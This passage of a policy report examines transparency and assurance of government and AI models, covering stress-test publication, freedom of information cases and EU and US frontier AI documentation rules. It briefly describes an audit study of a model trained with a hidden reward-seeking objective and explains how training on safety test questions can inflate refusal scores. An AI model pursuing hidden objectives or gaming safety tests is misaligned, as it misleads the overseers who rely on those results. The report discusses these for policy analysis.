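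Shorter documents seem easier to use. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public compared a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report. Developers gave the card 67 out of 100 for usability and the report 59, though some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. In a small pilot for *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), practitioners preferred reorganised model cards to the originals, but the paper says this is not definitive evidence that the new cards would improve their work.

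The compliance experts most resemble the officials who might read a system card, but rating a document is much easier than deciding whether to buy or approve the model it describes. A more useful trial would test whether readers make the mistake that the document warns against. For the school forecast, researchers could give two groups of planners the same spreadsheet, show only one group the warning against comparing neighbourhoods, and ask both where to build a school. If both groups used the district-wide total equally often, the warning would have failed, even if the planners who saw it said it was clear.

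### Testing the full procedure

No published trial appears to have tested the full assurance procedure, from specification to final sign-off. Such a trial would put a random selection of similar models through the procedure, then compare them with the rest on the errors that remained or the decisions that followed. Experiments on separate practices can't replace it, because an assurer who catches few errors alone might catch many more with a good specification and an analyst to question.

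The nearest equivalent for a frontier model is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in its training would reward. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This resembles a real review more than any of the spreadsheet experiments do, but four teams and one planted fault are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. A team given a model in an exercise also has more reason to be suspicious than staff preparing an ordinary release.

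The amount of work involved may help to explain why nobody has run a larger trial with government models. A commercial spreadsheet inspection takes a team of three to five people about 50 hours each, according to Aurigemma and Panko. A trial with 20 teams of three would need about 3,000 hours of skilled work before anyone studied the decisions.

A department could run a much cheaper experiment by asking two assurers to review the same model separately, then using the overlap to estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second assurer has found half of the errors the first one found. If the second assurer also found half of all the errors in the model, the total is about 20. Together they have found 16, which leaves about four. The true number is probably higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same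 errors, but the approver would know from even a low estimate that the model still had errors.

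## Publishing models by default

Departments that choose proactive disclosure can publish anything from a model's name to its full code. Suppose the council had put "forecast of first-year places" on a public list of its models. Parents in the north would have learned little more than that the forecast existed. A one-page description could have shown that the council was using a district-wide total to decide where to build, and anyone who remembered the river might have seen the problem at once. With the spreadsheet, parents could have split the figures by neighbourhood and found the 300 missing places.

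Parents might well have spotted this mistake faster in the description than in the spreadsheet, which few of them would want to read cell by cell. But a wrong formula would show up only in the spreadsheet.

### Lists of business-critical models

The Government Analysis Function advises departments to list their business-critical models every year. It thinks openness improves quality assurance inside departments, and encourages them to publish methods, models and, where possible, code.

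A department may leave a model off the list if a freedom of information exemption would apply, such as the one for national security, or if disclosure could damage commercial interests, disturb a market, or lead people to change their behaviour.

People who learn about a model may change their behaviour in harmful or useful ways. For example, the tax authority might have a model that compares landlords' tax returns with online adverts for rented homes. A landlord who hears about it might take down an advert and keep hiding the income, or might start declaring the rent, which would be a good reason to publicise the model. The authority could probably list it under a general name, such as "rental income model", without much helping landlords who want to keep hiding income. The risk of evasion is a stronger reason to withhold which adverts the model searches and what makes it flag a return.

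Readers can't tell from a published list of models whether it is complete. A department that lists 40 models may have no others, or it may have withheld ten, set a high threshold for "business-critical" or neglected the list, as many departments had when the National Audit Office looked in 2021. Departments could remove some of this doubt by publishing how many models they left out and why they omitted each one.

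### Records of algorithmic tools

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in 2021, is a template that public bodies fill in and publish for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record begins with a short explanation in plain language. A longer section covers who is responsible for the tool, why the organisation uses it, what data it relies on, how staff are involved in the decision and what the organisation has done about the risks.

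The standard and the list only partly overlap. A chatbot that answers questions about passports needs a record even if it isn't business-critical, while a forecast of oil revenue belongs on the list but probably needs no record.

The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than law, and later extended it to some other public bodies. In a March 2025 report on the use of AI in government, the Public Accounts Committee noted that departments had published only 33 records by that January, and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk.

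The number of records would mean more if readers knew how many tools should have one. Thirty-three records would be a good result if departments had 35 such tools and a poor one if they had 500. Each organisation decides which of its tools qualify, so an outsider can't easily work out how many there are.

The template suits general-purpose AI better than a list does, because it describes how one organisation uses a tool. A department that summarises letters with a commercial language model may know little about how the supplier trained the model, but it can still explain which letters it summarises, whether staff read the originals and what happens if a summary leaves something out.

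### How the Federal Reserve's stress tests set bank capital

The Federal Reserve has gone much further and published entire models, which help determine how much capital the largest US banks must have. Capital here is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

Each year the Federal Reserve devises an imaginary recession in which unemployment peaks at 10 per cent or more. It feeds detailed data from each bank into its models to project the bank's losses, income and capital through the recession. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how it uses these projections to set a requirement called the stress capital buffer. The Fed subtracts the lowest capital ratio it projects from the bank's starting ratio, then adds a year of planned dividends. The buffer can't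 be less than 2.5 per cent.

Suppose a bank has $60 billion of capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk), so its capital ratio is 12 per cent. If the models project a fall to 9 per cent and planned dividends are 0.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is 3.5 per cent, or $17.5 billion, on top of the bank's other capital requirements. With slightly different models, the projected ratio might fall only to 10 per cent. The buffer would then be 2.5 per cent, and the bank would need $5 billion less capital.

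The tests began in 2009, when the government was trying to restore confidence in the banks during the financial crisis. Officials found that 10 of 19 large financial companies needed another $75 billion between them. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury at the time, and recalled in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that nine of the ten found private funding within six months.

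The Fed tied the results directly to the buffer in 2020, partly because banks had complained that the earlier process was unpredictable. The change gave banks a stronger legal argument for seeing the models, which now set a binding requirement. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it.

### From a lawsuit to a final rule

The Fed already published its scenarios and a yearly description of its methods, but not in enough detail for a bank to reproduce the results. In December 2024 banking trade groups sued, arguing that the Fed should release its models and scenarios in draft and invite comments. The same month, the Fed announced it would. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, supported the reform but regretted that it came "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency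 in Stress Testing Framework*.

The formal proposal followed on 24 October 2025. According to *美联储拟公开压力测试模型与计算公式* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界, the Fed would publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, along with the reasons for choosing it and the alternatives considered. For example, a hypothetical equation might raise the projected loss on credit cards by 0.8 percentage points for every extra point of unemployment. Unemployment is the variable and 0.8 is the coefficient. The equation might assume that the relationship is the same in every state, and a limitation might be that the data include few deep recessions. A bank that knows all this can calculate how much capital another $1 billion of card lending would require.

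Under the proposal, the Fed would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments and finalize the scenarios by 15 February, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). It would also seek comments on "material" changes to the models before using them. A change would count as material if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average ratio across banks by at least 0.1. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, 0.2 percentage points is $1 billion of capital. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group writing with other trade associations, wanted the Fed to seek comments on every change.

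To make time for comments on the scenarios, the Fed proposed to test banks' balance sheets as of 30 September instead of 31 December, according to a staff memo from the Federal Reserve (2025). The industry group SIFMA also objected to this change, arguing that it would make the projections more volatile and cause practical difficulties. But the earlier date would help keep the test rigorous. If the Fed published a draft scenario on 15 October and tested December balance sheets, banks would have 11 weeks to rearrange their assets to suit the scenario.

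In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saying that this was the stagnation he had warned about. The Fed still ran that year's test, but the results didn't affect any bank's buffer. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020.

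The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the rules provide for annual comment on both scenarios and models. The Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. A bank with results of 3.5 and 2.5 per cent would therefore have a buffer of 3 per cent.

### The case for publication

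Banks have the staff and the motive to find mistakes in models that cost them money. The bidders in the West Coast rail competition had a similar motive, but officials would not let them see the model. Wider review could also catch errors that the Fed's economists all miss, because a bank's analysts may know things about commercial lending that the economists do not. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, two of the industry's main lobby groups, said in a joint statement that transparency and public participation had produced a better framework.

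Publication is also fairer to banks. If a bank must find another $5 billion because of one coefficient, it can reasonably expect to see that coefficient and argue against it, much as a company can read the tax law that determines its bill. People outside the industry benefit too. An academic who thinks the Fed underestimates losses on office buildings can now examine the equation, and Congress can ask why officials chose it.

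The Federal Reserve expects banks to plan better if they understand how much capital each line of business will require, which could help them lend more to households and companies. Economic theory offers some support for this. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analysed a regulator's choice between revealing and hiding its model. Revealing it led banks to game the test, but hiding it could make them avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. The regulator could fix the second problem by making the test easier, although some disclosure could still be better.

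### Why Barr voted against it

Barr cast the only vote against the final rules. A year earlier, he had objected that full disclosure was like handing out exam questions in advance. He argued that a test of whether banks can survive a crisis should include conditions they could not fully prepare for.

One of Barr's objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) challenges the claim that comments will make the models more accurate. He predicted that banks would complain about features that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that lower them. Suppose a model has ten errors of $1 billion each. Five overstate projected losses and five understate them, so they cancel out. If banks report only the first five and the Fed corrects them accurately, the model will underestimate losses by $5 billion. Academics and campaigners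 might report the other five, but they have less money for the work and less to gain from it.

Barr also expects banks to game the test, and some evidence suggests they have done so before. In the late 2010s, some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But as Barr explained in his 2025 speech, in a real recession the contracts would have run out and become far too expensive to renew. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

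Those banks did this without the Fed's equations, because they could guess the general shape of the scenario. The episode is good evidence that banks will game a test when they can, but it doesn't show how much more gaming the equations make possible. According to Barr, the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate the effect on capital.

Knowing the equations helps a bank game the test most where the equations are wrong. Suppose two kinds of loan would both lose 8 per cent in a severe recession, but the published model projects 8 per cent for one and only 5 per cent for the other. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second reduces its projected losses by $300 million without becoming safer. If the model had been right about both loans, the same move would have made the bank safer, and the test would have worked as intended.

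An outsider could notice the same error and report it, so the result depends partly on whether the Fed corrects it before a bank exploits it. A bank can start changing its lending in the next quarter, while the Fed may have to propose a correction, wait for comments and include it in the following year's test. Barr's worry about slow changes to the models therefore matters a lot for gaming.

Every other bank can see the error too. Barr fears that banks will invest less in their own risk management, rely on the Fed's models and crowd into assets for which those models project low losses, which he calls a "model monoculture". If losses on the second kind of loan then turned out to be 8 per cent, many banks would be short of capital at the same time. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether US banks are converging like this. The buffers have been frozen since the models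 came out, so banks have had little time to respond.

Barr's main historical example is the testing of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that the US government rescued in 2008. Their regulator had written its test, including the formulas, into a published regulation. Barr says the test became formulaic and missed the growing risks. In 2025 the Fed asked the public whether it should write its own models into regulation. The example is a strong warning against locking a model into law, but a regulator that publishes its model and keeps revising it might avoid missing risks in the same way.

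Barr also calculated that projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, equivalent to about $115 billion across the banks, if the Fed had used its proposed models of credit, market and operational risk in 2024 or 2025. The figure leaves out a change to the model of banks' income, which the Fed said would largely offset the others. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model relied on the industry's own estimates. The $115 billion measures the effect of changes the Fed proposed when it published the models, not the effect of publication, although Barr saw the changes as a sign that the models were already becoming more lenient.

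Barr would have preferred to stop using the stress tests to set capital. That would have removed the legal reason for publishing the models and let the Fed keep them confidential, vary the scenarios more freely and set the buffers by ordinary regulation. He accepted that the buffers would then be less tailored to each bank's risks. As he pointed out, publication may be impossible to undo, because the Fed released the full documentation in October 2025 when it asked for comments on publishing the models.

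### What the comments have changed so far

The final rules closely follow the 2025 proposal, according to Bao's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions did come from the public comments. The Federal Reserve noted that the 2026 scenarios attracted only five comments, and the final versions were much like the drafts.

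The Fed may still change one of the models. With the final rules, it opened another 60-day consultation on how it projects noninterest income, such as fees, so that the model better reflects how different banks earn money. This is part of the income model that Barr had criticised. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two hypothetical market shocks each year instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. That makes gaming the tests a little harder, since a hedge against one shock may be useless against the other.

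The Fed expects the reforms to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging two years' results would by itself roughly halve the swings if results varied at random from year to year, so the Fed could probably have made requirements steadier without publishing anything. The averaging will start in 2028 so that it includes only results from models that reflect public comments. Until then, there will be little evidence on whether the comments made the models more accurate or just more favorable to banks.

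### Publishing a model or publishing a test

The dispute is so difficult because the Fed's model is a test that the banks reading it have to pass. Many government models are not tests. If the Treasury published its forecast of oil revenue in full, oil companies would have little reason to produce less oil just to alter the forecast. The landlords' model is more like the Fed's, because the people it assesses could use the details to avoid detection.

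In frontier AI, the model is usually what is being tested. A developer does not make a model's next safety test easier to pass by publishing how it trained the model. Publishing the test questions can make it easier, because the developer might train the model on them, perhaps by accident if they have spread across the internet.

Suppose a safety test consists of 200 requests for help with making a weapon, and a model must refuse at least 198 to pass. A developer trains its model on those requests, and the model then refuses all of them. It might still answer a request that is worded differently. Like a bank's macro hedge, the high score would reflect preparation for the test more than safety.

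Testers could instead publish the rule, the pass mark, the scoring method and a few sample questions, and keep the other questions secret. Developers would know what their models had to do and could improve them honestly. But this works only if someone other than the developer holds the questions. A developer that wrote the questions could still train on them, although hiding them from the public may keep dangerous details from criminals.

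Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from spotting bad ones. If 20 of the 200 requests were actually harmless, a model could fail for giving sensible answers. The testers could reduce this problem by publishing each set of questions after replacing it, so that critics could check the old questions while developers faced new ones. The Fed would find this harder. It can write a new recession scenario every year, but it uses much the same models from year to year, so publishing an old model would reveal most of the next test.

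## Releasing models and explanations on request

If a public body has not published a model, outsiders may still be able to get it by asking. What they can get depends on who they are. Anyone can make a freedom of information request, which may produce a spreadsheet or some code. A drug company may have a right to a working copy of the model used in a decision about its product, and a person refused credit by a computer may have a right to an explanation.

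### Freedom of information

Under the UK's *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, anyone can write to a public authority and describe the information they want. The authority must confirm whether it holds the information and, unless an exemption applies, provide it. It has 20 working days to do so, but can take longer over the release if it has to weigh the public interest. It can also refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. Environmental information comes under separate rules, which allow up to 40 working days for complex requests, according to *When should a public authority respond?*, a guide from the ICO, the UK's information regulator.

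A parent could use the act to ask the council for its forecast of school places. But the right covers only recorded information, and under a code of practice reproduced by Legislationline, a request for an explanation does not count. The council would have to release the spreadsheet, but not its reason for using one total for the whole district unless somebody had written that reason down. The decisions log that the AQuA Book requires could therefore help parents as well as reviewers.

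Under one exemption, an authority can withhold trade secrets, or information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests, if the public interest favours secrecy. According to older guidance reproduced by the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, a trade secret qualifies without proof of harm, but other commercial information does not. A separate exemption covers information that a supplier provided in confidence. It is absolute, meaning that the act doesn't require the authority to weigh the public interest. A department that buys a model might rely on either exemption.

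A department can also withhold information about policy it is still developing. If ministers are choosing between two benefit reforms, officials might refuse to release the model that compares them. Once ministers have decided, the statistical information that informed their choice loses this protection. The model's results would presumably count as statistical information, but its code might not.

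Other exemptions protect national security, crime prevention and tax collection. The tax authority could use the tax collection exemption to withhold the rules its model uses to flag landlords. A certificate signed by a minister is normally conclusive evidence that the national security exemption applies, so a requester is unlikely to succeed by arguing that a particular model is harmless.

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, almost anyone can request records, and agencies normally have 20 working days to respond. The Act has nine exemptions, including ones for classified information, confidential commercial information and internal deliberations. If a requester sues, the agency has to prove that an exemption applies.

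### The car emissions model

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered how the exemption for deliberations applies to a model. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a model called OMEGA to forecast how carmakers would respond to limits on greenhouse gas emissions. For each manufacturer, OMEGA searched for the cheapest combination of technologies that would meet a given limit.

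The EPA had published five versions of OMEGA and used to share the latest one with anyone who asked. In August 2018 it proposed to freeze the limits at their 2020 level, and based the proposal on another agency's model instead. Four months earlier, the EPA had complained that this other model consistently overestimated the cost of compliance. Two environmental groups asked for the current version of OMEGA. The EPA eventually released the input files and the programs that prepare data and organise results, but withheld the "core model" that does the main calculations. It argued that the code would reveal its thinking about policy, such as whether to take account of how car buyers respond to prices.

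The judges disagreed, finding that any policy views were in the input files, which the EPA had already released, while the core model was "akin to a specialized calculator" that ran the same algorithms every time. The code might show which tools the agency had, but not why it had built them or whether it used them. For example, the last published version contained a module on car buyers that the EPA had never switched on.

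The court distinguished OMEGA from the programs in an older case, which a researcher kept changing as her hypotheses developed. A model that staff are still revising to explore their ideas may therefore be easier to withhold than one they run routinely.

The groups won on 1 April 2020, about 20 months after their request. The government issued the final emissions rule later that month. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, the groups asked the appeals court to put its order into effect sooner so they could study the model before deciding whether to ask for the rule to be reconsidered. The court refused, but a lower court agreed that the EPA should have only 10 days to hand over the model once the order took effect.

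### A working copy for a drug company

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advised the health service in England and Wales on which treatments were worth their cost. Its main measure was the cost of an extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY), roughly a year of life in full health. NICE generally accepted treatments that cost up to about £20,000 per QALY and seldom recommended those above £30,000.

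Suppose a drug costs an extra £1,000 per patient and provides 0.04 QALYs, which is £25,000 per QALY. If the true benefit is 0.05 QALYs, the figure falls to £20,000 and the drug becomes much easier to recommend. Anyone can redo that calculation by hand, but a real model combines many assumptions over several years of illness. A critic has to change those assumptions and rerun the model to find out which ones decide the result.

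When NICE restricted the use of Aricept, Eisai's Alzheimer's drug, it had given the company only a read-only copy of its model, which showed the formulas but did not let anyone run them with different assumptions. Eisai took NICE to court and won on appeal in 2008. Legal Action Group's case summary, *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, explains that fairness required NICE to supply a fully working version, because the model was central to NICE's decision and Eisai could not test its reliability without one. The judges accepted that supplying it would take time and money but thought a court should be "very slow" to let such concerns prevent its release.

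NICE had also argued that the model was confidential. A university had built it, but the government had commissioned and paid for it, and no secrecy clause in the contract prevented its release. The read-only copy already contained all the relevant information, so the judges gave the argument no weight.

The court ordered NICE to give the working model to everyone it had formally consulted and allowed them 42 days to respond, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. After the House of Lords refused to hear an appeal, NICE accepted that it had to release working models to consultees on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*. Consultees include manufacturers, patient groups and professional bodies. A member of the public who was not consulted would still have to rely on freedom of information requests.

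### When someone else owns the data

The judges in Eisai did not have to decide what happens when a model contains another person's secrets. That question arose a year later in the High Court case *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), about drugs for the bone-weakening disease osteoporosis.

NICE's model relied on Professor John Kanis's unpublished equations for how age, bone density, smoking and other factors affect the risk of a fracture. Kanis had shared them with the modeller, Matthew Stevenson, on condition that they stayed secret. Stevenson believed that even a read-only copy of the model would let people reconstruct the equations. NICE therefore released nothing, and the committee members who relied on the model had not seen it either.

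NICE's chairman, Sir Michael Rawlins, defended the use of secret data. He argued that important evidence about a new drug is often unpublished, and that its owners would stop sharing it if NICE broke its promises. Patients might then miss out on good drugs or receive dangerous ones.

The judge agreed that NICE could sometimes promise confidentiality if the material was important enough and NICE had tried hard to get permission to disclose it. Even then, NICE had to keep taking all reasonable steps to get permission, and it had not done so. Kanis had agreed in principle to share his equations and offered to meet NICE's chief executive to discuss terms, but the meeting never happened, and the two men exchanged increasingly irritable emails. Kanis later told the court that he would let named representatives of the consultees see the working model if they promised to keep his data secret.

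Government departments that buy AI could learn from this case that a supplier unwilling to publish its test results may still show them to a few named experts. Departments would have to ask, preferably before signing the contract.

### The Treasury's public model

The UK Parliament once went further than either court and gave everyone the right to run a government model. *Industry Act 1975, Schedule 5* required the Treasury to keep a model of the national economy on a computer and to let members of the public use it during office hours, for a reasonable fee, to make forecasts from their own assumptions. A trade union, for example, could have tested what a rise in public spending might do to unemployment without accepting the Treasury's assumptions about world trade.

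The Treasury also had to publish forecasts at least twice a year, with a margin of error where possible. From time to time, it had to analyse the errors that would have remained even if its assumptions had been right. Suppose the Treasury forecast growth of 3 per cent and the economy grew by 1 per cent. If the model would have predicted 2 per cent with the correct oil price and tax rates, one point of the error came from the assumptions and the other from the model. Few modern rules require anything so precise. The National Audit Office found that departments seldom publish any details of uncertainty.

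Users could explore only what the model covered. In October 1975 a Treasury minister told MPs that there was not yet an adequate model of the monetary sector (Hansard, 1975).

The duty lasted until 2011, when the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* repealed it. The same act gave a legal basis to the Office for Budget Responsibility, which had taken over the official forecasts.

### An explanation for a refused customer

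A person affected by a decision may find a working model much less useful than a clear account of what happened. In Austria, a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month mobile contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had concluded, using an automated assessment, that she might not be able to pay.

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told the woman that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and argued that telling her more would reveal a trade secret. The information also suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

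In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman who had failed an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

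A company cannot avoid this duty just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also held that Austrian law could not generally deny access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

This arrangement lets an official compare the company's explanation with the real calculation without publishing the formula. The customer still has to trust that official. She also had to wait more than five years for the EU judgment after an Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, because Vienna's city council declined to enforce that ruling.

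### Asking compared with publishing

| | On-request disclosure | Proactive disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what to ask for | People must know or guess that the model exists | Nobody has to ask, but the publisher chooses the contents |
| Delay | Weeks for a simple request, years for some disputes | None once published, though the material may be out of date |
| Depth | Can extend to code, a working model or one person's case | Often a summary, occasionally a full model |
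| Sensitive material | Officials or judges can weigh each item and sometimes limit who sees it | Anything published is available to everyone |

The best argument for proactive disclosure is that people often need it to know what to request. The environmental groups knew about OMEGA because the EPA had published earlier versions. Eisai and Servier knew about NICE's models because NICE published its assessments and consulted them. The National Audit Office found no public information about many models, and few people would think to request one of those. UK authorities have a duty to help people make requests, but only after those people contact them.

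Publication also helps people who cannot afford a legal dispute. Most people who have lost a benefit cannot pay lawyers the way drug companies and national campaign groups can. These court cases probably make requests look slower than they usually are, because people don't sue over requests that are answered on time. But contested requests may be the ones that matter most, and a model released after the decision is much less useful.

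On-request disclosure works best when a few people need to see something that would be harmful or unfair to publish. If NICE's only options had been to publish Kanis's equations or withhold them, it would have had to withhold them. His offer would have let experts from every consultee run the model while he kept the rights to his work. Freedom of information is less flexible because an authority cannot normally require a requester to keep released information secret.

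Requests can also produce details that no publisher would think to include. The Federal Reserve had a good idea of what banks would want to know when it published its stress-test models, but a benefits department can't predict which line of a medical file will matter to a claimant. The department could reasonably publish that it uses a model, with a short description and the model's test results, and release the details of individual cases only to the people concerned, on request.

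### What a benefit claimant could ask

Suppose a government department uses a commercial language model to summarise medical files. A woman with severe arthritis applies for a disability benefit and sends 60 pages of evidence, including an occupational therapist's statement on page 41 that she needs help getting dressed. The model's one-page summary omits this statement, and the official who reads the summary turns her down for lack of evidence that she needs such help.

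She would benefit most from requesting the summary itself, because she knows her own file and could see within minutes what was missing. She could also ask which pages the department had given the model and whether the official had opened the original file. Data protection law covers most of this information because it is about her. She would learn little from the model's code or a list of its training data.

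The department's instructions to the model might be just as revealing. If officials asked for "a list of diagnoses and treatments", the model could have followed the instructions perfectly and still left out the therapist's note. The fault would be in the specification, as it was with the council's forecast of school places. Like OMEGA's input files, the instructions would contain officials' choices, and she could request them under freedom of information.

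She could also ask how well the model had performed on files like hers, since a high score on a general reading test would not help her much. If staff had compared 200 summaries with the original files and found that 30 omitted important evidence, she would have a good reason to demand a fresh decision. She would also benefit from knowing if the department had never made such a comparison.

Her request would work only if the department had kept the records. The UK act covers information that an authority holds, or that somebody else holds on its behalf, so she usually couldn't get a developer's own test results unless the department had a copy. EU regulators can demand some technical documents from AI developers, but a claimant cannot. The department could partly solve this by requiring the supplier to provide the relevant results, and by saving every summary with the instructions and model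 version that produced it.

The claimant could also ask the department to run the model again, much as Eisai wanted to rerun NICE's model. A language model may give a different answer each time, so one new summary would not prove much. Suppose staff ran her file 20 times and the note was missing from 8 summaries. If they then moved the note to the first page, ran the file another 20 times, and found it missing from none, that would be good evidence that the model tended to miss material deep in a long file. Staff could discover this without seeing inside the model, but the supplier would have to keep the old version available.

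Explaining why the model had left out the note would be much harder. Dun & Bradstreet presumably knew how it had calculated the credit score and did not want to reveal it. With a language model, it may be that nobody knows why it left something out. The claimant could ask the model to explain the omission, but she could not rely on the answer. Even giving a court everything the developer had might not reveal the reason.

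The EU right to an explanation might not apply to her, because it covers decisions based solely on automated processing and an official made this one. The official's involvement might not rule it out, though, since Dun & Bradstreet only supplied an assessment and the phone company refused the contract. If the right did apply, the department could not cite the model's complexity as a reason not to explain the decision. It might have to stop relying on summaries for decisions it could not otherwise explain. UK courts do not have to follow the ruling.

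The simplest remedy for her own claim would be for another official to read the whole file. The department could then correct its decision without explaining the model. But other claimants might never learn that their summaries had left something out, so a welfare charity would have even more reason than she does to ask for the test results.

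## What frontier AI developers must document and what they publish

A department that uses a language model to summarise medical files can check the summaries against the files, but it depends on the developer for most other information about the model. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to document much of this information. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027. Under all three laws, developers publish some documents and give others only to officials. The EU also requires them to give information to businesses that build products on their models.

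### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The AI Act sets out these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way of meeting them. According to the European Commission, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

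The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, in which each item is marked for particular readers. The main divisions follow two annexes to the Act:

| Information | Businesses building on the model | AI Office, on request | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Not required |
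| Input and output formats, technical needs | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Training data | Type, origin and preparation | More detail, including how the company chose it | Separate summary |
| Main design choices, with reasons and assumptions | No | Yes | Not required |
| Computing power and energy used | No | Yes | Not required |

National authorities can see the form only through the AI Office, and only when they need it for their own supervision, for example to check a risky product that one company has built on another company's model.

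If a Dutch software company used a frontier model to build a tool that summarises medical files, and sold it to a benefits agency, the company would learn the longest text the model accepts, so it could work out whether a 60-page file fits. It could also ask the developer for other information it needs, and signatories promise to answer within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. The form doesn't entitle the agency to anything, so it has to get what it needs from the software company. A claimant can read only what the developer chooses or has to publish.

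In the Commission's template for the public training summary, developers list the main datasets, describe other sources in general terms and name the internet domains that supplied the most text (the top 10 per cent for a large company). A newspaper could check the list of domains to see whether the developer had copied its website, but the list would not show the claimant whether the model tends to overlook an occupational therapist's note.

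A developer can fill in "intended uses" by describing either the uses it intends or the ones it restricts, in about 200 words. The form's examples include translation, data analysis and customer support. These are too broad for the validation the AQuA Book describes, because nobody can say how accurate "data analysis" should be without knowing what decision depends on it. The agency would have to write its own statement of use and validate the tool against that.

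The part of the form closest to an assumptions log covers the reasons and assumptions behind the design, and only the AI Office receives it. Signatories keep each version of the form for ten years, so an official investigating an accident could look up what the developer had assumed at the time. Developers of free, open-source models need not complete the form unless their models pose systemic risk, but they must still publish the training summary.

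### What the safety and security report adds

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter also send the AI Office two documents without being asked. One is a framework that explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks. The other is a Model Report, which applies the framework to a particular model and is normally due by the time that model goes on the EU market.

The Model Report covers the risks the company identified, its test results, its safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. The company must also justify releasing the model and describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. Suppose a company considers its model safe because a filter blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses. The company should state in advance that the justification depends on the filter, so that everyone knows to reconsider if users find a way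 around it. This is more useful than a sunset date, because the filter could fail at any time.

The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a company reports that its model refused 95 per cent of dangerous requests, an official can read the sampled answers and check whether they were refusals. Five samples are too few to confirm the score, but they might show that the requests were harmless or that the model gave the dangerous part of an answer before apologising.

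The public may get only a summary, which signatories promise to publish "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. For example, a developer could reasonably leave out how its virus filter works. It could also decide that no summary was necessary, which outsiders would struggle to dispute without seeing the report.

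### California and New York

California's SB 53 is narrower than an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

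New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to match California's law more closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) records her complaint that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026.

| | California | New York |
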